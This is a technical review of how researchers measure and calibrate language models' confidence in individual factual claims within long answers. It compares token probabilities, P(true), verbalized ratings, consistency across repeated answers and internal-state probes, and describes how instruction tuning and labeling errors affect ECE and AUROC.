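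Adjusting the model's confidences to fit the checker would worsen calibration, because a claim with a 90% chance of being true would end up with a confidence of 0.54. Hanada and Futami observed this effect outside language modeling when they added simulated labeling errors to a data set on incomes and adjusted several models' predictions to fit the faulty labels. Average ECE, measured against the original labels, rose from 0.066 to 0.092. When they corrected for the labeling errors before adjusting the predictions, it fell to 0.008.

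Their correction is also the same as Lee and colleagues', applied separately at each confidence level. It assumes that the checker's error rates are the same at every level, which is doubtful for long answers. Obscure facts are hard to confirm with a search engine, and models are probably least sure of them. The checker would then reject a larger share of true claims at low confidence than at high confidence, as in the example with two wrong labels.

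Random errors have a simpler effect on AUROC. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label has a probability e of being flipped, then

> measured AUROC = (1 − 2e) × real AUROC + e

If true and false claims are equally common and a random 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect AUROC of 1 becomes 0.90, and 0.80 becomes 0.74. An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't change, so random label errors make good confidence measures look more like bad ones.

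VeriScore's errors are more one-sided, since most are wrongful rejections. If the errors Amatya and colleagues found in their audit were unrelated to the model's confidence, they would shrink the gap between AUROC and 0.5 by 38%, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.69.

Systematic errors can also change which confidence measure ranks best. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared measures on sets of short questions and graded the answers with different programs. They then chose the most favorable grading program for each measure. Answer length, a crude confidence measure, ranked among the top three in 31% of cases with the reference grading and in 56% with the most favorable program. They recommend calculating the AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results.

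Labeling errors also limit what *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* can establish. In a check of 30 samples, the researchers found an error rate of 6.4%, counting both badly split claims and wrong verdicts. If most of these errors went in one direction, they could account for much of an ECE of 0.10. A checker with that error rate also can't reliably confirm that a model meets a standard of 0.01. The errors are less of a problem for the comparison between claims and responses, because both levels use the same labels.

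### What a calibration figure describes

ECE depends on the prompts, the confidence measure and the checker as well as the model, although people often quote it as a property of the model. A model that assigns every claim a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero on prompts where 70% of its claims are true. The same model has an ECE of 0.30 on harder prompts where 40% are true.

Real models show similar variation. When Llama 3 8B rated its claims from 0 to 10, its ECE was 0.035 on LongFact and 0.268 on biographies. With consistency-based confidence, the figures were 0.085 and 0.100. The ratings were better calibrated than consistency-based confidence on LongFact but much worse on biographies, so neither result on its own would justify calling the model well or badly calibrated.

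The source used to check claims can matter just as much. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, switching from the web to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points. The switch would not change a model's confidence, so a model that looked well calibrated against the web would look about 20 points overconfident against Wikipedia.

Calibration results also depend on whether researchers adjusted the confidences first. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports raw values. Amit and colleagues first convert most scores to a scale from 0 to 1, using part of their data to fit the conversion. The conversion that gave them the lowest ECE replaces each score with the share of correct units in its bin. It also worsened the AUROC, partly because units in the same bin end up with the same confidence. The conversion may be one reason they found ECE fairly stable between single units and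 whole lines, while the other study found large differences between claims and responses. Amit and colleagues also scored each line directly instead of averaging over its units.

Developers rarely publish any of these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They argue that developers could start reporting calibration now for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, where correctness is easy to define. They note that researchers have not yet agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for open-ended text. Until researchers agree, ECEs for long answers can be compared across studies only if the studies used the same prompts, confidence measure, checker and bins.

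## Ways of measuring a model's confidence in a claim

A model has no single level of confidence in a claim, so different measurements may give different results. Suppose it writes that Kalai's birthday is 3 July. A researcher can look up the probabilities the model gave to "3" and "July" when it wrote them, or ask it whether the claim is true and look up the probability of the answer "True". The researcher can also ask the model to rate its confidence out of 10, have it write ten more biographies of Kalai and count how many give the same date, or train a small classifier on the network's internal activations. These five methods need different kinds of access to the model.

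| Method | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each word or word fragment | Little, sometimes a second small model |
| P(true) | Probability of the word "True" | One short question per claim |
| Verbalized rating | Text only | One short question per claim |
| Consistency | Text only | Several more full answers, then comparisons |
| Internal-state probe | Values inside the network | Labeled training data, then very little |

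### Token probabilities

At each step of writing, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, turn these probabilities into a confidence for each claim. The simplest method they compare multiplies the probabilities of the claim's words:

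> confidence = P(word 1) × P(word 2) × … × P(word n)

Multiplying the probabilities of a claim's words penalizes long claims. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a two-word claim gets 0.81 and a ten-word claim gets 0.35. Perplexity avoids this by averaging over the words. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of their probabilities, or 1.11 for both claims. A third method uses the highest entropy at any word in the claim. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the candidates for that position, and it is high when many candidates share the probability.

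All three methods mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. Suppose a model writing a biography has reached the words "She graduated in" and gives a probability of 0.40 to "painting", 0.10 to "art", 0.20 to "acting" and 0.30 to "1998". It then writes "painting". Only "acting" would contradict that choice. "Art" is a looser word for the same subject, and the 0.30 for "1998" only means that the sentence might have given a year instead of a subject.

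Fadeeva and colleagues' own method, claim-conditioned probability, ignores the first two kinds of uncertainty:

> P(words with the same meaning) / P(words with the same or a contradictory meaning)

In the example, this is (0.40 + 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20), or 0.71, whereas the plain probability of "painting" is 0.40. To sort the candidates, the method substitutes each one for the original word in the text. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to compare two texts, then classifies the new version as implying the original, contradicting it or doing neither. The calculation excludes candidates that do neither. Words such as "the" automatically get a value of 1, and the claim's confidence is the product of the values for all its words.

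Claim-conditioned probability usually works better than the simpler methods. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, tested how well several methods found false claims in biographies by Mistral 7B. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing scores the share of claims that are false, here 0.29. Claim-conditioned probability scored 0.50, while the simpler methods scored 0.36 to 0.42. On books and historical events, however, claim-conditioned probability was no more than 0.01 ahead of average entropy.

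Estimates of the time these methods add differ widely. Shelmanov and colleagues found that claim-conditioned probability added 8.6% to the time needed to write the answers. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues report in *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) that running NLI models can take longer than writing the answers. They also note that these models are mostly trained on English and do worse in other languages.

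One method replaces the NLI model with word counts from Wikipedia. For each token, it lists the tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. "699" and "499" share many neighbors because either can fill the same slot in a sentence, so the method treats them as contradictory. "An" and "the" share fewer. A token gets a high uncertainty score only if the model's probability is divided among candidates that contradict one another. Synonyms also fill the same slots, so the method could wrongly treat them as contradictory, but in a check of 100 pairs it rated them much less contradictory than other related words.

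Dentan and colleagues compared the methods on 16 models and four European languages. Claim-conditioned probability was slightly better overall, but the new method was at least eight times as fast and needed no graphics processor. The new method was also better at picking out the most suspicious claims. At thresholds where each method found no more than a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78% of the claims flagged by the new method were false, compared with 69% for claim-conditioned probability.

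### Asking the model about the claim

Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write certain words, while P(true) measures how likely it is to label a claim true when shown the claim afterwards. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* prompts the model to evaluate a statement from its internal knowledge and reply only "True" or "False", then uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. A second version of the prompt also names the topic, which helps when a claim could apply to several people or things. For Llama 3 8B, naming the topic raised the AUROC on WildHallucinations from 0.79 to 0.84 but made no difference on biographies.

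Asking a model to rate its confidence needs no access to probabilities, so it works with any chat model. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* asks for a number from 0 to 10. Bouchard and colleagues offer six phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and convert them to 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. With so few steps, many claims get the same rating, which then can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

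Both methods judge each claim independently of the others. They are also fairly fast. On the hardware used for *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, questioning the model about its claims took 30 minutes for 500 answers, compared with 1.3 hours for the consistency methods.

### Repeated answers and the problem of silence

Consistency methods rest on the idea that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it makes up. The researcher splits the original answer into claims, has the model answer the same prompt several more times, and checks each claim against each new answer. The check can be a yes-or-no verdict from a language model or a probability from an NLI model. Averaging over the m new answers gives the confidence:

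> confidence = (1/m) × Σ support for the claim in answer j

LUQ, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for sentences, and a variant called LUQ-atomic does it for claims.

Many of the new answers won't mention the claim, so a method needs a rule for handling them. Suppose that of ten new answers, four support the claim, one contradicts it and five don't mention it. If the method counts those five against the claim, the confidence is 4/10, or 0.4. If it ignores them, the confidence is 4/5, or 0.8.

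*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested both rules with 20 fresh answers per prompt. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, ECE was 0.100 and AUROC was 0.83 when answers that did not mention a claim counted against it. When they did not count against it, both measures were worse, with an ECE of 0.374 and an AUROC of 0.64. The results for Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B were similar.

This is probably because a model's other answers seldom directly contradict the details it invents. If a model makes up an award, its other biographies may omit it or invent a different one, and neither contradicts the first. If omissions don't count, a claim that appears in one fresh answer and is missing from the other nineteen gets a confidence of 1. Llama's average factual precision on these biographies was only about 48%, so if its ECE of 0.374 came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence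 was about 0.85.

If answers that omit a claim count against it, true but minor facts get low scores, because an answer of limited length can't include everything the model knows. General statements get high scores because they recur from answer to answer. In biographies, these include remarks that a person is famous or had a great impact on the field, which appear mostly near the beginning and end. The average consistency score is lowest in the middle, where the specific facts are.

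Bouchard and colleagues provide a second test of the two rules, using an NLI model's probability that an answer implies a claim, p(e), and its probability that the answer contradicts the claim, p(c). Scoring each answer by p(e) alone lowers a claim's score when an answer doesn't address it. LUQ's formula, p(e) / (p(e) + p(c)), is meant to prevent this. Scoring by p(e) separated true claims from false ones better than LUQ's formula in all ten combinations of model and prompt set. For calibration, LUQ's formula had the lower ECE in five combinations, the higher in four, and tied in one.

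The gap in ECE may be smaller here because these models got 65% to 79% of their claims right, so high confidence was less often misplaced. The formulas also differ from the rules in the earlier test. LUQ's formula doesn't drop answers that are silent on the claim. If p(e) is 0.02 and p(c) is 0.01, the answer is almost certainly silent, yet it adds a score of 0.67 to the average.

### Graphs and questions

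Counting how many answers support a claim treats every answer alike. Jiang and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method in 2024, which Bouchard and colleagues describe and test. It splits all the answers into claims, merges the duplicates and draws a graph with a line between each claim and every answer that supports it. The number of lines from a claim is then the ordinary consistency score. The graph also allows other measures, such as closeness, which is high if a claim is few steps from everything else in the graph:

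> closeness = smallest possible total distance / actual total distance

Suppose there are 10 answers and 30 different claims. The smallest possible total distance for a claim is 68 steps, one to each answer and two to each of the other 29 claims. Now suppose a claim appears in four answers that together contain 20 of the other claims. If the other six answers are three steps away and the remaining nine claims are four steps away, the total is 98 and the closeness is 68/98, or 0.69. The share of answers supporting the claim is only 0.4. Unlike that share, closeness also increases when a claim appears alongside many others.

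Another approach is to turn each claim into a question, ask the model that question several times and compare the replies. Farquhar and colleagues adapted one such method, semantic entropy, to long answers in 2024. A program groups replies with the same meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups, which is zero if all the replies agree.

Measuring the entropy of a model's replies to a question about a claim works badly when the claim is very small. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The obvious question is what her profession was, but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. If three of six replies were "comedian", two were "actor" and one was "writer", the entropy would be 1.01, more than half the maximum for six replies, although every reply is correct. Asking whether Ryan was an actor avoids the ambiguity but puts the answer in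 the question. The original sentence listed all five professions, and a question about the whole list has one correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger units, each containing several atomic claims, and got better results.

Asking questions also requires the most model calls. For an answer with 25 claims, Bouchard and colleagues' formulas give 11 extra calls for plain consistency with ten fresh answers, about 31 for the graph method, and 176 for one question per claim with six replies each.

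### How the consistency methods compare

Bouchard and colleagues tested all of these methods on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote one original answer and ten more for every prompt in two sets: FActScore's 500 biographies and the 400 science and geography prompts in FactScore-STEM-Geo. The table shows the range across the five models.

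| Measure | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain consistency, p(e) | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Graph, closeness | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Graph, PageRank | 0.69–0.77 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Questions, semantic entropy | 0.59–0.63 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.16–0.24 |
| Verbalized rating | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.06–0.28 |

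Plain consistency had the highest AUROC in three of the ten combinations and was within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. The graph method needed three times as many comparisons for about the same result. Ten fresh answers were also more than necessary. Increasing the number from one to three raised plain consistency's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, but increasing it beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

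Few of the methods had an ECE below 0.1. PageRank's ECE is high because its scores are not probabilities. They measure how often a random walk around the graph would land on a claim and add up to 1 over the whole graph, so each one is tiny. Its ECE is therefore almost the same as the share of claims that are correct. PageRank still ranks claims fairly well, and an adjustment like the one Dawid mentions for weather forecasters could put its scores on a sensible scale.

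AUROCs may be higher on biographies partly because their subjects vary more in fame, since a method can raise its pooled AUROC by assigning low confidence to all the claims in an unreliable biography.

A confidence measure with an AUROC of 0.67 can be of little use for deciding which claims to accept. For Llama 4, the researchers looked for the confidence threshold that gave the highest F1 for identifying correct claims. On science and geography, three quite different methods reached an F1 of 0.843 or 0.844. About 73.4% of the claims were correct, so accepting every claim would have given an F1 of 2 × 0.734 / 1.734, or about 0.847. On biographies, plain consistency reached 0.84, slightly better than the 0.81 from accepting every claim.

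### When every answer repeats the same error

The main objection to consistency is that a model can repeat a claim that is wrong. If the training data contain a popular falsehood, the model may include it in every answer, and the falsehood then gets a confidence close to 1 regardless of the number of samples.

Abbasli and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, tested this with short questions. Their formula mixes the frequency of a claim across repeated answers with a second score, based on a verbalized rating or on token probabilities:

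> confidence = α × frequency + (1 − α) × second score

On TruthfulQA, whose questions draw on common misconceptions, the settings chosen for three small open models used frequency alone. The AUROCs were 0.15 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.28 for Mistral 7B, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the ordinary trivia questions of TriviaQA, where the formula mixed both scores, the same models' AUROCs were between 0.55 and 0.62.

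These results fit the objection, but other figures in the paper's table cast doubt on them. The table also lists the average error rate as claims are accepted in order, from most to least confident. For these three models, that average was 0.5% or less. If false claims really tended to have the highest confidence, the average would be higher than the overall error rate, so fewer than one claim in 200 could have been labeled false. The AUROCs would then depend on a handful of claims, and such a low error rate is implausible for small models answering questions designed to cause mistakes.

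The objection is therefore sound in principle, but this experiment used short questions and doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. On biographies, AUROCs of up to 0.80 show that most false claims do not recur as reliably as true ones. Repeated errors could account for much of the gap between these scores and a perfect AUROC of 1, but low scores for true claims that the model rarely mentions reduce AUROC just as much.

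Asking a model to rate its own claims can miss false ones, since a model that has learned a falsehood may also rate it as true. On TruthfulQA, the setting for GPT-4o used only the verbalized rating and had an AUROC of 0.37, though this too probably rests on very few false claims. Abbasli and colleagues recommend combining confidence with outside evidence or cross-examination by a second model.

### Why mixing methods helps

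Consistency and direct questions can fail on different claims. A true but minor fact may be missing from most of the fresh answers, yet the model may label it true when asked. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compared and then combined the two approaches. The table shows its results for Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | ECE, biographies | AUROC, biographies | ECE, WildHallucinations | AUROC, WildHallucinations |
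|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, silence counts against | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.111 | 0.820 |
| P(true), claim alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.192 | 0.793 |
| P(true), topic given | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.125 | 0.835 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.053 | 0.798 |
| Consistency and rating combined | 0.041 | 0.852 | 0.043 | 0.883 |

The last row uses a weighted average of the two confidences, A and B, with a weight that shifts when they disagree. Multiplying out the paper's formula shows that it takes the ordinary weighted average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

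> combined confidence = weighted average − γ × (B − A)²

If consistency is 0.4, the rating is 0.9 and the two have equal weight, their average is 0.65. With γ = 0.1, the paper's example value, the combined confidence is 0.625.

Such a small penalty can hardly explain the whole gain in calibration. A plain weighted average had an ECE of 0.109 on biographies. For the penalty alone to lower the ECE to 0.041 with γ = 0.1, the two confidences would typically have to differ by more than 0.8. The researchers tuned each formula's settings on separate data, and different weights or a larger γ may account for much of the improvement. The gain in AUROC depends less on the formula, since the plain average already raised it from 0.831 to 0.844.

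Combining a rating with P(true) did not improve calibration. Both are the model's judgments of a finished claim, and their scores correlated more closely with each other than with consistency. Ratings and P(true) also decline from the beginning of an answer to the end, while consistency is lowest in the middle. Averaging two measures helps most when their errors differ, because the errors then partly cancel out.

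### Reading the network's internal values

As a model writes, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from such internal values whether the model is writing something false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on answers to thousands of prompts from LongFact and a larger set of their own. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, marked the names, dates, citations and similar details in each answer and labeled them as supported or not. The simplest probe calculates

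> p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the token's hidden state in a layer close to the output, w and b are values learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The score for a name or date is the highest p among its tokens, because the error may lie in just one of them, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model itself.

On long answers, the probes did much better than methods that require no training. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of questions. HealthBench consists of medical prompts that the researchers kept out of the training data.

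| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with additions to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Part of this advantage may come from the labels. The probes were trained on Claude's labels and then graded against labels from the same procedure, so they could have learned its mistakes. For example, the procedure counts a detail as false if the search finds too little information, so a probe could learn to flag obscure names. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, the procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 84% of them.

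Even the better probe finds only about 70% of the false details at a threshold where it also wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. In an answer with 40 true details and 10 false ones, it would catch about seven of the errors and wrongly flag four true details. The probes also target single details, so they may miss a false connection between two real people. Obeso and colleagues consider them too unreliable for use in products.

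Shelmanov and colleagues trained a somewhat larger classifier, with about 10 million parameters, to score whole claims. It uses the model's token probabilities and its attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. GPT-4o labeled the training claims by reasoning about them, without search, so the classifier may have learned to accept false claims that GPT-4o labeled as true. Labeling the answers to 3,300 biography prompts cost about $100.

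On Mistral's biographies, the classifier scored 0.66 for finding false claims, against 0.50 for claim-conditioned probability. It was trained only on biographies but also scored higher on the seven other topics tested, for example 0.47 against 0.27 on films. A version for Gemma 2 9B, trained on English, did better than the untrained methods in Russian, Chinese and German. Running the classifier added 5% to the generation time.

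The two studies differ on which internal values to use. Shelmanov and colleagues found that classifiers using hidden states quickly began to memorize their training examples, and that attention weights worked better. Obeso and colleagues got good results from hidden states alone. Their training set was larger and covered many more topics, which may have prevented the memorization.

It is debatable whether a probe's output is the model's own confidence. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe built on one model to check another model's answers, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The probe must therefore rely largely on signs of error in the text, or on knowledge that the models share, rather than on anything specific to the model that wrote the answer. This matters little for finding errors, but it is important when studying what a model knows about its own knowledge.

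### Conflicting results on ratings and token probabilities

Results differ across studies on whether ratings are better than probabilities taken from the model's output. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, ratings had a lower ECE than P(true) on LongFact for all three small models. On biographies, ratings had a much higher ECE for two of the three. P(true) with the topic given had a higher AUROC than ratings for every model on every prompt set.

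These results are compatible if the models tend to give nearly every claim a high rating. High ratings suit LongFact, where most claims are true, but they produce severe overconfidence on biographies, where Mistral and Qwen got about half or more of their claims wrong.

Abbasli and colleagues compared ratings with the average token probability of the whole response. When the models reasoned step by step for both methods, ratings had the lower ECE in four of ten comparisons. For GPT-4o, ratings had a much higher ECE on TriviaQA (0.310 against 0.027) but a much lower one on TruthfulQA (0.159 against 0.488). If nearly all the TruthfulQA answers were labeled true, as the error rates suggest, whichever method gives higher confidence values will have the lower ECE on that dataset.

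Answer length also matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues found that token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 on TriviaQA but only 0.74 on LongFact. A trivia answer may be a single name, so nearly all the uncertainty is about which name is right. In a long answer, much of the uncertainty is about what to mention next and how to phrase it, and claim-conditioned probability removes both of these kinds. Success on short-answer questions is therefore weak evidence that token probabilities will work on a biography.

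How well token probabilities predict factual accuracy also varies between models. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the probabilities over each biography and measured their correlation with the share of correct claims. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. This may be because the Gemini models reason before they answer. If that reasoning already determines the biography's content, even a wrong date would be highly probable when the model writes it.

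## How instruction tuning changes calibration

Most of the models that researchers test on long answers are instruction-tuned. On short questions, base models usually have better-calibrated probabilities, and many researchers have concluded that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training to predict text favors probabilities that match real frequencies.
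2. Instruction tuning favors something else, such as answers that people rate highly.
3. The model's probabilities therefore move toward 0 and 1, and its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.
4. The same thing happens to the factual claims in long answers.

Experiments on short questions largely support this account, though with exceptions. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether it holds for long answers.

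### Early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(true) and found that it was better calibrated when the prompt included more worked examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) rose after instruction tuning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) points out that the GPT-4 report covered only one model and did not analyze how the distribution of the model's confidence changed.

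Also in 2023, Tian and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models' verbalized confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), none of this work separated the effects of instruction tuning from those of the chat format, because researchers had always tested tuned models in that format.

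### Why predicting text favors accurate probabilities

In pretraining, the loss for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, one continuation is correct 60% of the time and another is correct the other 40%. If the model gives the first a probability of p, its average loss is

> −0.6 × ln p − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.696 at p = 0.7 and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at the true frequency, p = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model toward the true frequency.

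Calibration on words does not automatically extend to answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it often does extend. If a model gave its most likely answers a probability of 70% but they were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by making every phrasing of those answers slightly less likely. Training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. They prove that a model is calibrated on answers exactly when no such improvement remains. They assume that training finds all the easy improvements, and have only partial proofs of this.

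More than 650 experiments tested the theory on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. Each model answered every question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of replies that gave its most common answer. Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they replied with a phrase or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

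Base models were also miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, but there they were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, yet it made up only a modest share of the replies. This fits the theory, since a model can't predict the result of a calculation it has not yet done. Similarly, a model starting a biography may be unable to predict which award it will mention six sentences later, so the theory gives little assurance that even a base model is calibrated for such details.

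### Six models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They prompted each tuned model both with the same plain text as the base model and in the chat format, which marks separate turns for the user and the assistant. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's letter. The table shows the ECE.

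| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the format, but the models' confidence rose much more.

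The increases in ECE vary widely between models. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase from tuning would be 9.3 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the chat format raised ECE slightly more than tuning did (2.9 points versus 2.2). Gemma 3 4B, in the chat format, answered 58% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.42, which is about what it would have if it were completely certain of every answer it chose.

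The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but its figures seem to cover only the chosen answer. If Gemma had put all its probability on one option each time, its ECE over all four options would have been only about 0.21.

The researchers also asked the models for their confidence directly. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. These are the average ECEs for the six models:

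| Confidence measure | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning raised ECE for every model on all three measures. The chat format had a less consistent effect, and it improved P(true) for three of the six models. The percentages that base models wrote were also badly calibrated. This does not contradict the theory of pretraining, which concerns the probabilities a model gives to text rather than the percentages it writes.

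### Stretched confidence and lost information

Rescaling a model's confidence scores can correct overconfidence only if the model still tends to give true claims higher scores than false ones. Researchers disagree about how well instruction tuning preserves this ordering.

Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities that models from five providers assigned to answer letters on four multiple-choice datasets. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question. The researchers argue that rescaling cannot help these models, because their probabilities no longer contain the information it would need. Mistral's models were an exception, and some reasoning models also kept their probabilities spread out.

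In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five tuned models on seven sets of questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option, or to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the models' confidence was much too extreme, with ECEs between 0.18 and 0.41, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86.

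The two results do not directly contradict each other. Müller and colleagues found that P(true) failed on long answers to mathematical and scientific questions, and they summarized its performance by correlating confidence with accuracy across bins. That correlation weights a bin of a few answers the same as a bin of thousands, so it can be poor even if most answers are ranked correctly by confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, so we cannot tell from their experiments how much rescaling could repair the damage from tuning.

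### Answers presented as the model's own

A chatbot that rates its confidence is normally judging text from its own earlier turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters by placing the same answer either in the assistant's turn, before the user asked how confident the model was, or in the user's turn, along with the question. The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. Each range covers the averages for P(true), percentages and phrases.

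| Test | Added confidence | Added ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.16–0.27 | 0.10–0.26 |
| MMLU without answer options | 0.08–0.20 | 0.06–0.18 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.10–0.20 | 0.08–0.14 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08–0.11 | 0.06–0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 0.08–0.22 | 0.08–0.11 |

Each MMLU question has four options and only one is correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

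The researchers call this "ownership bias". They suggest that a model treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, because otherwise it would have produced a different one. The effect opposes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would raise confidence in the user's answers. To reduce the bias, they put the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence rating, which requires no retraining.

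The experiment does not completely isolate ownership, because the wording also changed. For example, when asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. On MMLU, three quarters of the answers shown to the model were wrong, so anything that lowered its confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. The open-ended tests are better evidence on this point, and they show a similar but smaller effect.

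It is also unclear whether the remedy helps a reader find errors. Confidence in correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily in both versions, and lowering the confidence of every claim by the same amount would not change their ranking. Long-answer methods that extract claims and ask about each one in a new prompt probably already have this benefit. The effect matters more to someone who reads a chatbot's biography of Kalai and then asks, in the same conversation, how sure it is of the birthday.

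### Overconfidence in other languages

Companies rarely publish enough about their training to show which part of it changed a model's calibration. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* by tuning three base models themselves. They trained only on example conversations in widely used languages, with no human ratings or reinforcement learning, and tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. The table shows averages over the 42 languages for models trained on OpenHermes, one of the training sets.

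| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Tuning also made the models more confident in languages missing from the training examples. In Yoruba, confidence rose although accuracy did not change. The one exception to the general pattern was Mistral 7B, whose ECE on the 29-language test fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 after tuning.

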